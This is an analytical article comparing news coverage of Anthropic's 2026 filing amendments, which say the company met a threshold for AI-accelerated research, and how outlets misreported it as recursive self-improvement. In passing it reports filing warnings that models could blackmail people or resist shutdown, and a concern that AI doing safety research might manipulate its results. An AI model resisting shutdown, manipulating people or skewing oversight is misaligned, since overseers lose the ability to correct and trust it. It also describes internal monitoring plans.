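A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. But the acceleration test is about the pace of progress across models, and in November Anthropic met the test without finding that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, the duty to arrange an external review may not apply until Anthropic labels a particular model "highly capable". The first delay commitment could apply sooner, because it also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Anthropic has not explained how the November determination affects either promise, which is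 probably the most important practical question the filing leaves open.

Other duties applied before the threshold and still do. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from automated R&D or misalignment than any model it has already analysed publicly.

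#### Goals that already applied

Pearl wrote that Anthropic "must now" take the security and monitoring measures he listed. His list matches the policy, which lists them in a table beside the threshold, after the words "We will". But "now" is misleading, because the same measures were already in the February version. Anthropic also says in a footnote that this column summarizes commitments made elsewhere and should not be read "as indicating any separate or additional plans".

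Many of them come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of targets that Anthropic calls public goals and "not hard commitments". Work on some had finished or was well under way before November:

- Anthropic had launched its ambitious security research projects by 2 April, according to the company's log of policy updates.
- Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its goal of outperforming the bug bounties on 6 October, five weeks before it met the threshold. The goal set in February was narrower than the one in the policy, since it covered only the automatic filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

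Under its "eyes on everything" plan, Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with the published principles for Claude. Meeting the threshold makes the plan more urgent, because the company expects AI to do more of the work that the logs would record, but it does not create a new obligation or a deadline.

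#### Recommendations to the industry

The most demanding measures are in a separate column, addressed to every leading developer. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not significantly help even users backed by the most powerful states to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly level 4 of the five security levels that the think tank RAND devised for protecting AI models from theft. The protections should also hold against the developer's own staff, including its chief executive.

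The developer should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. This is hard to show because by then AI systems might be doing much of the safety research and might be able to manipulate the results, so Anthropic calls for very high standards of evidence.

Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. It promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the matching standards. The last report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

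## How did outlets report the first amendment, before the threshold was met?

Journalists who wrote about the threshold between 2 and 4 November had less information than those who wrote later. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had not designated any current model as exceeding it. An accurate report had to convey that uncertainty and explain that the threshold concerns the pace of AI progress. Most of the reporters compared here conveyed the uncertainty somewhere in their articles, but fewer explained the threshold correctly.

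Four outlets published articles on the amendment within thirteen hours of one another, starting on the evening of the filing. Hunt's article for the news site El-Balad went online at 8:54 p.m. in New York, and Rijo's article for PPC Land, a site about digital marketing, followed 31 minutes later. ITHome's report was out by the next afternoon in Beijing. Samaniego (2026), in *Anthropic advierte que podría estar cerca de que la IA se mejore sola*, covered the amendment for the Argentine technology site Cultura Geek at 11:30 a.m. Buenos Aires time on the day after the filing. The Chinese outlets DoNews and Xinzhiyuan also reported on the amendment in the same few days.

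These are mostly specialist sites, so their coverage doesn't show how Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times, Axios or CNBC handled the same passage.

| Author or outlet | Headline, in English | What is near or crossed? | What the article added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNews | "Anthropic: may soon reach the threshold for AI markedly accelerating R&D" | The threshold, possibly near | What Anthropic had changed since October |
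| Rijo, PPC Land | In substance: costly short-term computing pushed Anthropic into a quarterly loss | Nothing: the headline is about the accounts | The threshold sentence, quoted in the second paragraph |
| Hunt, El-Balad | "Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A" | An "RSI threshold", near | "May", and the fact that Anthropic had designated no current model |
| ITHome | "Anthropic warns: AI recursive self-improvement is close at hand" | Recursive self-improvement, near | "May", and a translation of the whole passage |
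| Samaniego, Cultura Geek | "Anthropic warns that it could be close to AI improving itself on its own" | AI improving itself, possibly near | A milder claim, that future models could bring Anthropic closer |
| Xinzhiyuan | In substance: AI self-evolution has already crossed the red line | Self-evolution, crossed | The line was only close |

### The accounts and the small print

Rijo led with the accounts, which was defensible because they covered a completed quarter, while the sentence about the threshold was a forecast with no date. Quarterly revenue had grown to $17.0 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but Anthropic had gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. The company attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts,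 and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations.

Rijo still put the forecast in the second paragraph, quoted its key words exactly and did not rename it. A summary for lay readers then explained that the company's AI could soon speed up the company's research "enough to trigger extra safety rules". That is the clearest short version of the threshold in any of these articles, because "enough" shows that the acceleration has to reach a certain size. "Extra" is a little strong, since most of the threshold's precautions already applied.

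ITHome saw the same imbalance but drew a different lesson from it. The site told its readers that most outsiders were looking at the soaring revenue and costs, while the small print held another major piece of news. Both judgements can be right, since the threshold sentence was a tiny part of an amendment that consisted mostly of accounts, but it may still matter more in the long run than one quarter's loss.

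Rijo did the most to separate new text from old. The article described the amendment as an update of the accounts, which doesn't explain the new sentence about the threshold. Rijo reported that within a week Anthropic had raised its commitment to Google's cloud service from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion and filled in a total for its computing commitments that it had left blank in October. The customer counts had not changed, nor had the arrangement of special shares that gives the founders and the company's trust their control. DoNews also reported what Anthropic had added, and Cultura Geek advertised Samaniego's article as an account of "what changed in a week".

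Without a comparison like this, reporters can easily present old text as news. Hunt wrote that the gap between growing capabilities and the means of controlling them was "now part of Anthropic's own disclosure, not just outside speculation". It had already been part of the disclosure for a week, because Anthropic had warned in October that its models might advance faster than its work on security and alignment. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it had missed an acceleration before and that it might soon meet the threshold.

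### One sentence, retold

In its sentence about the threshold, Anthropic wrote that it might be approaching a faster pace of progress. Reporters changed who was approaching it, how certain the approach was, and what lay ahead.

The American technology news site TechCrunch was an early source for coverage of the amendment. Hunt credited it in the headline and opened with the words "Anthropic told TechCrunch on Monday". "Told" suggests an interview, but everything else Hunt attributed to the company matches text in the amendment, which anyone could read on the SEC's website. Hunt quoted the filing but not TechCrunch, so readers can't tell from the article whether the phrase "RSI threshold" came from TechCrunch or Hunt.

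| Step | Wording | Who or what is approaching? | What is near? | Is "may" still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's amendment | "we may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" | Anthropic | A faster pace of AI progress | Yes |
| Hunt, first paragraph | Future models "may imminently meet its RSI threshold" | Future models | An "RSI threshold" | Yes |
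| Hunt, headline | "RSI Threshold Nearing" | The threshold itself | An "RSI threshold" | No |
| ITHome, paraphrase | Anthropic may soon reach its own standard for recursive self-improvement | Anthropic | Recursive self-improvement | Yes |
| ITHome, headline | "AI recursive self-improvement is close at hand" | Recursive self-improvement itself | Recursive self-improvement | No |

ITHome named no source for its report, and nothing in it shows that the site had read Hunt. Both started from the same amendment, so the table compares retellings of a sentence and doesn't show that one outlet copied another.

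Both articles kept "may" in the text but dropped it from the headline. The larger mistake, reporting a pace of progress as recursive self-improvement, was already in the text, so restoring "may" to the headlines would not have corrected it.

Hunt's change to the subject of the sentence gives a wrong idea of how Anthropic would meet the threshold. The test concerns progress across models, and Anthropic later met it without finding that its newest model had crossed the threshold, which would have puzzled a reader who expected a particular future model to cross it. Further down, Hunt gave the sentence correctly, with Anthropic as the subject and the policy's definition in quotation marks.

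ITHome's paraphrase is more misleading because it refers to Anthropic's "own" definition of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic published a strict definition of that term in June, but the amendment's sentence refers to the safety policy's definition of accelerated progress. ITHome printed its translation of the passage directly below the paraphrase, and the translation doesn't contain the term "recursive self-improvement", so an attentive reader could have caught the error.

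ITHome also wrote, near the top of its article, that the filing "appears" to warn that Anthropic is about to develop models capable of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic was unsure whether this would happen, but ITHome expressed doubt only about its own reading of the filing and presented the development as imminent.

DoNews, writing in the same language, kept "may", "soon", "threshold" and the idea of acceleration in its headline. Leaving out the company's name and punctuation, that headline is 17 characters long and ITHome's is 14, so lack of space doesn't explain ITHome's wording. The DoNews headline is imprecise, because the threshold concerns how fast AI capabilities improve, and a company could speed up its research a good deal without doubling that rate. But it would have given readers the right general idea.

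### What translation added

ITHome usefully translated the threshold passage in full, but some of its word choices made the passage sound more alarming than the original. It translated "dramatically accelerated progress" as 爆发式技术进展, roughly "explosive technological progress". Doubling the pace of AI progress would be a very large change, but "explosive" suggests progress that keeps accelerating on its own.

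The same adjective had appeared earlier in the article, where ITHome defined recursive self-improvement as the stage at which AI becomes so good at training itself that its capabilities undergo "explosive" growth (爆发式增长). The filing's phrase and this definition share no distinctive word in English, but both use "explosive" in Chinese, so a reader who had just seen the definition would naturally take "explosive technological progress" to mean recursive self-improvement.

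ITHome also translated "threshold" as 红线, "red line", in Anthropic's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding "this threshold". A red line is a limit that nobody should cross, but Anthropic's threshold marks a level of acceleration that calls for stronger precautions, and the company expected to reach it. The translation makes reaching the threshold sound like a breach. A little later, in its own summary, ITHome used 门槛, the ordinary word for a threshold.

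Some of the Chinese wording was milder than the original. Anthropic wrote of managing risks "as we approach" recursive self-improvement, while ITHome described the company as approaching it "step by step". DoNews's headline called the acceleration 显著 ("marked" or "significant"), which is weaker than "dramatic".

ITHome reported Anthropic's prediction about human supervision as an intention. It said the company does not intend to "safely" let Claude design models without supervision, which is an odd thing to rule out. The word "safely" is left over from the prediction and makes sense only if the sentence is about what Anthropic will be able to do.

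Hunt paraphrased Anthropic's sentence closely but then overinterpreted it, writing that Anthropic was telling investors that human oversight remains necessary "for as long as the company can enforce it". Anthropic's sentence contains nothing about enforcement or how long oversight will last.

### Near to what?

Reporters meant different things by "recursive self-improvement", so whether it was near on 2 November depends on the definition. Hunt defined it as "a point where AI could begin accelerating its own development". Anthropic had written in June that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this "is speeding up our work". By Hunt's definition, then, recursive self-improvement had begun months before the filing, and its threshold could not still be "nearing" when the headline appeared.

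Samaniego's explanation has the same problem. The subheading described recursive self-improvement as AI that speeds up the development of its successors, which Claude was already doing.

ITHome's definition is more demanding because it requires both that a system be very good at training itself and that explosive growth result. It is also hard to apply, since it doesn't specify how fast growth must be to count as explosive. Anthropic's threshold at least specifies an amount, a doubling, and the passage ITHome translated contains no claim that meeting it would lead to explosive growth.

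ITHome then wrote that pessimists see recursive self-improvement as an irreversible disaster in which AI evolves beyond human control and may pursue its goals regardless of the damage. Optimists, it said, expect a powerful tool for raising productivity and making scientific discoveries. This is a fair sketch of the wider debate, and ITHome added that many people had dismissed the term as a buzzword when it became popular earlier in the year, or as a goal that was hard to define and impossible to verify. But the disaster scenario comes just after the announcement that Anthropic is about to build such models and well before the sentence about the threshold. A reader could easily conclude that the company had warned investors of an approaching loss of control rather than an increase in speed.

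Anthropic links the threshold to recursive self-improvement, so a journalist could fairly have reported that the company might soon meet a threshold designed to detect the beginnings of that process. This wording would have kept the connection without equating the two.

### Headlines and the text beneath them

Hunt's article largely corrects its headline. It uses the words "may imminently meet" three times and describes the company as in a "narrow middle ground" between warning about future models and making a claim about present ones. That was an accurate account of Anthropic's position on 2 November. The article gets the threshold's name wrong, but someone who read to the end would have had a fairly good idea of how close Anthropic thought the threshold was.

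ITHome's article corrected its headline but also reinforced it. It reported that Anthropic was relying on its next models, not its existing ones, and that no current model had crossed the line. It also raised the possibility that the warning was promotion. But its closing paragraph returned to the headline's words, saying that if Anthropic judges that recursive self-improvement is close at hand, perhaps people should take that judgement seriously and build rules to match. Anthropic had not made that judgement. ITHome supported its conclusion by pointing to Claude's leaps in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity during the year, which are good evidence that the models were improving quickly but much weaker evidence that they could soon build their successors without people.

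The Chinese web portals Phoenix and Sina posted copies of ITHome's report six minutes apart on 3 November. The Sina copy, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进（RSI）近在眼前* (2026), credits ITHome under its Chinese name and adds the English abbreviation to the headline. Both sites announced that recursive self-improvement was near, based on one newsroom's reading of the amendment.

Samaniego's headline kept the conditional that Hunt's and ITHome's dropped, with "podría estar cerca" ("could be close"). But it was wrong about what could be close. Its last word, "sola", means "alone" or "unaided", and AI that improves itself unaided nearly matches Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement. Samaniego's subheading made a more modest claim, that Anthropic's next models "could bring it closer" to recursive self-improvement, and the amendment supports this well.

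Cultura Geek also gave the article a separate page title, which browsers show on a tab and search engines often use for a link. It translates as "Recursive self-improvement: Anthropic sees it as near", without a conditional. The most accurate of the four lines is the short description, where Cultura Geek wrote that Anthropic had notified the SEC that it could soon cross a key threshold. A reader who saw only the title could therefore form quite a different idea of what Anthropic had disclosed from one who saw only the description.

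Xinzhiyuan made the most obvious mistake. It announced in its headline that AI self-evolution had already crossed the red line, but wrote in the article that the line was close. Neither version of the filing available at the time supported the headline. The determination of 10 November didn't make it right either, because Anthropic said then that it had met a threshold for the pace of AI progress, and still had not said that its AI was evolving by itself.

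## Was Gizmodo right that an alarm had been "triggered"?

By 16 November, when Gizmodo published Pearl's article, Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. A journalist could therefore accurately report that something had happened, which had not been possible two weeks earlier. Pearl may not have seen the latest text, since Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day after the article was published.

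"Triggered" is defensible because Anthropic had met a condition in its own policy, but "alarm" is harder to defend because it suggests that the company had detected AI improving itself. Pearl explained most of this well in the body of the article, but the opening sentence makes a separate mistake about Anthropic's current technology. Readers who stopped early would therefore have come away with a much less accurate account than those who read on.

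### The headline and the link preview

The headline on the page is "Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered". The title in the page's metadata, the hidden text that search engines and social networks use to describe a link, is "Anthropic's Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered". By leaving out "Says" there, Gizmodo made the claim in its own voice.

Readers could see either headline. The page's Threads and Reddit share buttons use the version with "Says". The Facebook button sends only the article's address, so Facebook builds a preview from the metadata. Editors often write or change headlines, so Pearl may not have chosen either one.

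Dropping "Says" from a title usually presents a company's claim as fact. That is less misleading here, because Anthropic wrote in its policy that it will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that the conditions hold. Outsiders can argue that Anthropic judged the evidence badly, but its determination puts the threshold into effect. However, neither title mentions a threshold. Both are about recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had made no determination about that.

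Keeping "Says" has a drawback too, since it makes "alarm" look like Anthropic's word. The word "alarm" doesn't appear in any of the passages Pearl quoted from the filing.

The preview also lacked the article's most useful line, the subheading directly under the headline on the page: "RSI isn't happening, but a 'threshold' has been breached that affects company policy." In the metadata, Gizmodo instead wrote that Anthropic's technology had "breached" a threshold and that the company now had to take care over self-improving AI. Anyone who saw only a preview built from the metadata would have read about the alarm but not the statement that RSI isn't happening.

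### Is it true that "RSI isn't happening"?

The subheading goes slightly further than the filing. In the passages about the threshold, Anthropic neither claimed nor denied that recursive self-improvement had occurred, and the support for a denial comes from elsewhere.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The company wrote that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and judged that its ability to speed up Anthropic's research was in line with current trends. A model that falls well short of the staff can't replace them, so it can't build its successor alone.

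That evidence was ten weeks old by the time of the second amendment, and Anthropic had released a better model in between. In an evaluation of Mythos 5.2 based on observations from 23 September, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before publication, though METR approved the final version.

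The subheading's "isn't happening" is therefore a little too confident, but it is the best reading of the evidence if recursive self-improvement means AI building its successor without people, which is probably what most readers would have had in mind. Pearl defined it more vaguely, as "the theoretical point at which AI technology can improve itself", which leaves open how much people may help. If any contribution from AI counts, the process has begun, because Anthropic wrote in the passage the article quotes at length that its use of AI was already accelerating its research.

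### "Its technology has breached the threshold"

Pearl began by writing that Anthropic "quietly said last week that its technology has breached" the threshold. "Quietly" is fair, since Zinner had found no announcement outside the filing, but the rest of the phrase is the article's clearest factual error.

Anthropic wrote that "we have met this threshold". Pearl made the claim about the company's technology instead, which readers will naturally take to mean the technology it has now. Anthropic had ruled out that reading by writing that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had also said that it did not consider Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold.

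The policy's wording gives Pearl some excuse. Anthropic calls this a "capability threshold" and introduces it by describing AI systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams. A reader who stopped there would think the threshold depends on whether a particular system has that capability. The test based on the pace of progress comes two paragraphs later, and it can be met if Anthropic expects that pace but hasn't yet observed it. But Pearl had read that far, because he used the words "observe or expect" to identify the right part of the policy.

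"Breached" suggests failure, as with a contract or a dam, whereas Anthropic said the threshold was "met". The company had planned for this threshold and expected to reach it, so reaching it broke no rule.

Pearl also repeated the mistake after correcting it. After explaining that Anthropic had relied on expectations, Pearl introduced the list of precautions with the words "If Anthropic's tech really is where it says it is", though Anthropic had made no such claim about its present technology.

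### The body of the article

Between those two slips, Pearl was careful. He quoted the key passage from the second amendment at length, compared it with the first amendment and told readers which phrase had disappeared. He also made clear when he was inferring, writing that Anthropic "seems to be saying" that the relevant part of its policy has "kicked in". "Kicked in" is a better metaphor than the headline's, because a rule kicks in when its conditions apply, whether or not anyone has detected an emergency.

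Pearl bolded the words "we made a determination that we have met this threshold" in the quotation and acknowledged adding the emphasis. The grounds for the determination are in ordinary type, so someone skimming the article might miss them. But Pearl quoted the full sentence and interpreted it correctly, writing that Anthropic was announcing "a revised determination" and apparently not a sudden technological advance. That is the most accurate short account of the news in the article, and it is hard to reconcile with a headline about an alarm.

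Pearl then described the determination as "based on speculation", which understates the evidence. To support that description, he repeated Anthropic's words about what it expects from future models but left out the rest of the phrase, "and our overall rate of progress", which Anthropic may have measured at least in part.

According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that leading indicators, the early signs of a change in pace, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had read the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. A further increase of about 1.5% would then have made it a doubling. Anthropic also believed that its models had been "a key factor" in sustaining the faster pace, though it attributed the original 2025 speed-up to other causes.

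The 1.97 figure looks more precise than it is. METR's later estimate had a range of about 1.3 to 3, and Zinner reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. But Anthropic may already be close to a doubling and expects its next models to speed things up further, so its forecast is based on data and "speculation" is the wrong word for it.

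Pearl had one good reason to be suspicious, although he didn't give it. Anthropic has kept its forecasts for future models private, so readers can't tell whether they are careful or skewed by hope or worry. He could have written "based on an unpublished forecast", which would have made the point without implying that the company had simply guessed.

### Can an alarm sound before the harm?

Anthropic itself uses the word "trigger" in its policy, where it considers adding earlier thresholds that would "trigger less demanding versions of the mitigations". It would also consider the acceleration scenario "to have occurred" once it observes or expects the doubling. Since Anthropic uses the past tense even for a doubling it only expects, it has little basis for objecting when a journalist writes that its condition "has been triggered".

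A good alarm goes off early enough to be useful, and people who hear a smoke alarm don't assume that the house has burned down. METR's term, "early warning threshold", is close to a definition of an alarm. On this view, Gizmodo's headline means only that a warning designed for recursive self-improvement has gone off, which is compatible with the subheading's denial.

This defence works for the timing, since Anthropic designed the threshold to apply early.

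The alarm metaphor fits the cause less well. A smoke alarm goes off early in a fire, but only once there is smoke. The closest equivalent in the filing is the acceleration that Anthropic said was already under way, and Anthropic did not say that this had reached a doubling. It based its determination partly or wholly on what it expected to happen. Acting on a forecast may be sensible, but people wouldn't usually describe it as an alarm being triggered.

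An alarm also goes off whether or not its owner wants it to, whereas Anthropic wrote the rule, assessed the evidence and decided when the threshold applied. The wording "has been triggered" leaves out Anthropic's role. Pearl's later phrase "a revised determination" does make clear that there was a decision, but readers who stopped before it would have missed that.

The alarm metaphor would have better suited the policy that Anthropic replaced in February. Under that policy, GovAI explained, each capability level had its own required safeguards, so reaching a level called for a specific response, as a fire alarm does.

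### What the company "must now" do

Pearl named three precautions. In the policy, Anthropic lists five under the heading "our plan as a company".

| Anthropic's plan | Pearl's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fund and complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Explore ways to reach "unprecedented levels of security" | Completing the projects became exploring |
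| Log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats | Reach total awareness of what its models are doing | The plan covers human staff as well as models |
| Assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings | Not mentioned | Omitted |
| Find more potential jailbreaks internally than all the participants in its bug bounties | Test itself so well that bug bounties become redundant | Outperforming the bounties became replacing them |
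| Publish Risk Reports on the other four, with review by at least one disinterested outsider | Not mentioned | Omitted |

(A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.)

Pearl's summaries are recognisable, and a short news article has to leave things out. The one about bug bounties is the least precise. A company's own testers could find more jailbreaks than outsiders do and still miss some that an outsider would catch, so the bounties could remain useful.

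The phrase "must now" is the larger problem, because these plans already existed. Anthropic had completed its bug bounty goal in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system and comparing it with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September.

Pearl also left out the full external review and the conditional promise to delay development, both of which do depend on the threshold. In an article about what the threshold changes, asking whether the determination had activated them would have been more useful than listing work already in progress.

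Two weeks after Pearl's article, Anthropic took steps that look more like a response to an alarm. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had postponed the first and largest stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. Amodei wanted time to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment.

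These are two of the threshold's main concerns, so the delay shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down over them. But Rojas reported that Amodei was not responding to any specific safety or security incident and wanted to hold Anthropic to a "higher standard of safety". It sounds like Anthropic was preparing for what it expected, which is also the best description of the determination.

### What readers would believe

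Someone who saw only the headline would probably think that Anthropic had a way to detect self-improving AI and had just detected some. Nothing in the headline suggests a forecast or a policy about the pace of research.

Someone who read the whole article would know that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and that Anthropic was relying on expectations. They might still believe that Anthropic's current technology had crossed a line, creating new duties. The article had mostly calmed the reader down, but Pearl brought back the idea in the headline by ending the discussion with the founders' remark about "AI systems building themselves" without explaining that it could refer to the future.

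Four days before Gizmodo's article, Zinner's newsletter introduced the same news with the line "Anthropic says it has met an important safety threshold". The line omits what the threshold measures, but it is true.

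## Does the filing support "may have achieved" or "dangerously close"?

Gizmodo could point to a decision Anthropic had made, but NewsBytes and Developpez.com made claims about recursive self-improvement itself. NewsBytes wrote that Anthropic "may have achieved" it, and Developpez.com wrote that Anthropic was warning that Claude was "dangerously close" to it. No version of the filing supports either claim as worded, but "dangerously close" has more basis because it exaggerates things Anthropic did write.

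The Developpez.com article was online by 3 November, so it can't have drawn on anything later than the first amendment. Its opening lines refer to Anthropic's "derniers documents financiers" ("latest financial documents"), which fits an amendment that consisted mostly of accounts. It is less clear which version NewsBytes had, so its phrase needs checking against both amendments. The verdict on NewsBytes covers only that phrase, which the article may qualify elsewhere.

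### How a threshold becomes an achievement

To get from the filing to "may have achieved", a reader has to go through several steps.

| Step | First amendment, 2 November | Second amendment, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has met the threshold | Not supported: it "may imminently" do so | Supported |
| AI has therefore doubled the pace of AI progress | Not supported | Not supported: expecting a doubling is enough |
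| Doubling the pace is the same as recursive self-improvement | Not supported | Not supported |
| Anthropic may therefore have achieved recursive self-improvement | Not supported | Not supported |

If NewsBytes relied on the first amendment, the argument fails at its first step, because Anthropic was writing about something that might happen soon. The second amendment supports only that first step.

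The claim that doubling the pace amounts to recursive self-improvement has some support outside the filing, since Anthropic intended the threshold to capture the "onset" of that process. But meeting the threshold by observation would then mean only that the process had started, while "achieved" suggests that it is complete.

The word "may" makes the NewsBytes claim look cautious, but it expresses a different doubt from Anthropic's. "May have achieved" implies that the answer to whether Anthropic has achieved recursive self-improvement already exists inside the company, and that nobody outside is sure of it. In the filing, Anthropic was mainly uncertain about what its future models would do, which it could only estimate.

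The best argument for NewsBytes's choice of tense is that there was also some doubt about Anthropic's current pace. In its system card, Anthropic had called its judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold "uncertain", and METR thought it plausible that even the July models had crossed it. A reporter could therefore have written that Anthropic "may already have doubled its pace of progress", but would have needed METR's work and the system card as sources, because the filing doesn't give a figure for the current pace.

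That doubt doesn't apply to AI building its successor without people. Although Anthropic had overlooked a change in pace before, it could hardly fail to notice a new model that none of its researchers had worked on.

The most recent public figures before the filing also showed people still closely involved. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported for the Associated Press on 18 September that about 90% of Anthropic's research and development was done in "collaboration" with Claude, the company's term for work in which the model does large chunks under close human direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August, but Huamani wrote that Claude was not yet working completely autonomously, even on the 26% of the work that it led.

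### Is there a definition that makes "may have achieved" true?

NewsBytes may have meant something looser by "recursive self-improvement" than Anthropic did in June, as others have. Axios used the term in May for AI that speeds up AI research. In a technical essay on Substack, the writer kenhuangus described recursive self-improvement as a feedback loop in which a system helps to design, build and test its successor, which is then better at the same kind of work. Under this definition, the loop "may be weak, partial, and heavily supervised" and still count as recursive self-improvement.

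In its June essay, Anthropic also wrote of "full recursive self-improvement", which suggests that there could be a partial kind.

However, a looser definition doesn't rescue the phrase, because it makes "may" wrong instead.

| Meaning of "recursive self-improvement" | Had it happened by 10 November? | Verb that fits |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to build AI | Yes, for years | "Has achieved" |
| AI speeds up AI research | Yes, according to Anthropic | "Has achieved" |
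| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Unclear, but Anthropic expected it | "May have achieved" |
| AI builds its successor without people | No sign of it | "Has not achieved" |

If any contribution from AI is enough, Anthropic achieved recursive self-improvement long ago, and the uncertainty in "may" is unwarranted. If the process has to speed up research, Anthropic said in the second amendment that this was already happening. Under the strict definition, "may" suggests a real possibility for which the company had given no evidence.

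"May have achieved" fits only if recursive self-improvement means doubling the pace of AI progress. That definition has some support in what Anthropic wrote about the purpose of its threshold. But few readers would guess it, and NewsBytes would have had to explain it for the phrase to be accurate.

In the essay, kenhuangus argued that once the loop exists, whether AI can assist researchers matters less than which parts of the work still need people and how quickly those parts are shrinking. This suggests a better question for reporters, who can answer it with numbers and without deciding whether Anthropic has "achieved" anything.

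### The Developpez.com headline

The French headline is 32 words long and contains several claims. The table gives it in full and in order, with a translation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

| French | English | Nearest support in the first amendment |
|---|---|---|
| "Anthropic met en garde que son IA Claude est dangereusement proche" | "Anthropic warns that its AI Claude is dangerously close" | Anthropic "may imminently meet" a threshold for the pace of AI progress |
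| "de la capacité RSI," | "to RSI capability," | The safety policy covers risks "as we approach" recursive self-improvement |
| "où l'IA est capable de s'auto-améliorer et de s'auto-construire," | "where AI is able to improve itself and build itself," | Anthropic discussed Claude building its own successors, as something not yet possible |
| "un chemin plus rapide vers l'AGI," | "a faster path to AGI," | None in the passages about the threshold, recursive self-improvement or supervision |
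| "mais incontrôlable" | "but an uncontrollable one" | Capabilities could improve faster than safety measures |

Most of the headline has some basis in the filing. Its main errors are in how it combines those parts and in the certainty it adds.

The Developpez.com headline makes Claude the subject of a present-tense verb and contains neither "may" nor "future". It is therefore about the AI people were using at the time, whereas Anthropic had been writing about future models.

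French reporters conventionally mark a claim they haven't verified by putting the verb in the conditional. "Claude *serait* dangereusement proche" would have meant that Claude was reportedly dangerously close. Developpez.com used the plain "est" ("is"). The phrase "met en garde que" is unusual, since French speakers normally write "avertit que" for "warns that". It reads like a translation, so the wording may have come from an English-language report.

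### Close to what, and how close?

The headline takes its urgency from one statement and its subject from another. Anthropic used "imminently" about the threshold, which concerns the pace of progress. It used "approach" about recursive self-improvement, in a passage describing the purpose of its safety policy. Anthropic didn't claim that recursive self-improvement was imminent.

Something can "approach" a point while still far from it. Anthropic didn't say how far it had left to go, or what Claude would have to learn to do before it could build a successor alone.

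Better evidence for "close" comes from outside the filing. According to Huamani, Claude led none of Anthropic's model research and development in February and about a quarter of it by August. If that share kept growing by 26 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% around January 2028, well before the end of 2028, the date to which Clark had given a better than 60% chance. This calculation is crude, because the tasks people still lead may be the hardest to hand over, which would slow the trend, and better models could speed it up. Humans also supervise the work Claude leads, so even 100% would not be full autonomy.

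A year or two is a short time for a change this large, and it would be reasonable to call recursive self-improvement close on the basis of these figures. But the headline attributes that judgement to Anthropic, as a warning, and the attribution can be false even if recursive self-improvement is close.

### Is "dangerously" fair?

The most direct support for "dangerously" in any version of the filing is a warning about recursive self-improvement itself. In the passage of the first amendment that ITHome translated, Anthropic told investors that using AI to develop more capable AI could create major safety risks, especially if this greatly accelerated progress.

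Anthropic had also warned of many dangers in the first filing. *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (虎嗅网, 2026), published by the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu the day after the filing, counted nine risk factors about safety, six of which concerned AI itself. Among them it listed weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), a blog post collecting coverage of the filing, quoted a report by Carly Page of The Register that the filing's warnings included models that could blackmail humans, resist being shut down or create "existential risks". Recursive self-improvement was therefore one item in a longer list of possible harms, published a week before Developpez.com called the disclosure "une véritable bombe" ("a real bombshell").

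Mowshowitz read the same first filing and thought that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If he was right, a journalist had good reason to describe the risks more bluntly than the company did, but should have presented that judgement as their own. Developpez.com instead attributed it to Anthropic by writing that the company "warns" that Claude is dangerously close.

These warnings describe harms that could happen, not an emergency on 2 November. "Dangerously close" suggests an emergency, because people use the phrase when a small further movement would cause harm. In the amendment, the danger depends on whether safety work keeps up with the models. Anthropic could move a long way towards recursive self-improvement without much danger if its precautions improved just as quickly, but could be in serious danger much earlier if they didn't.

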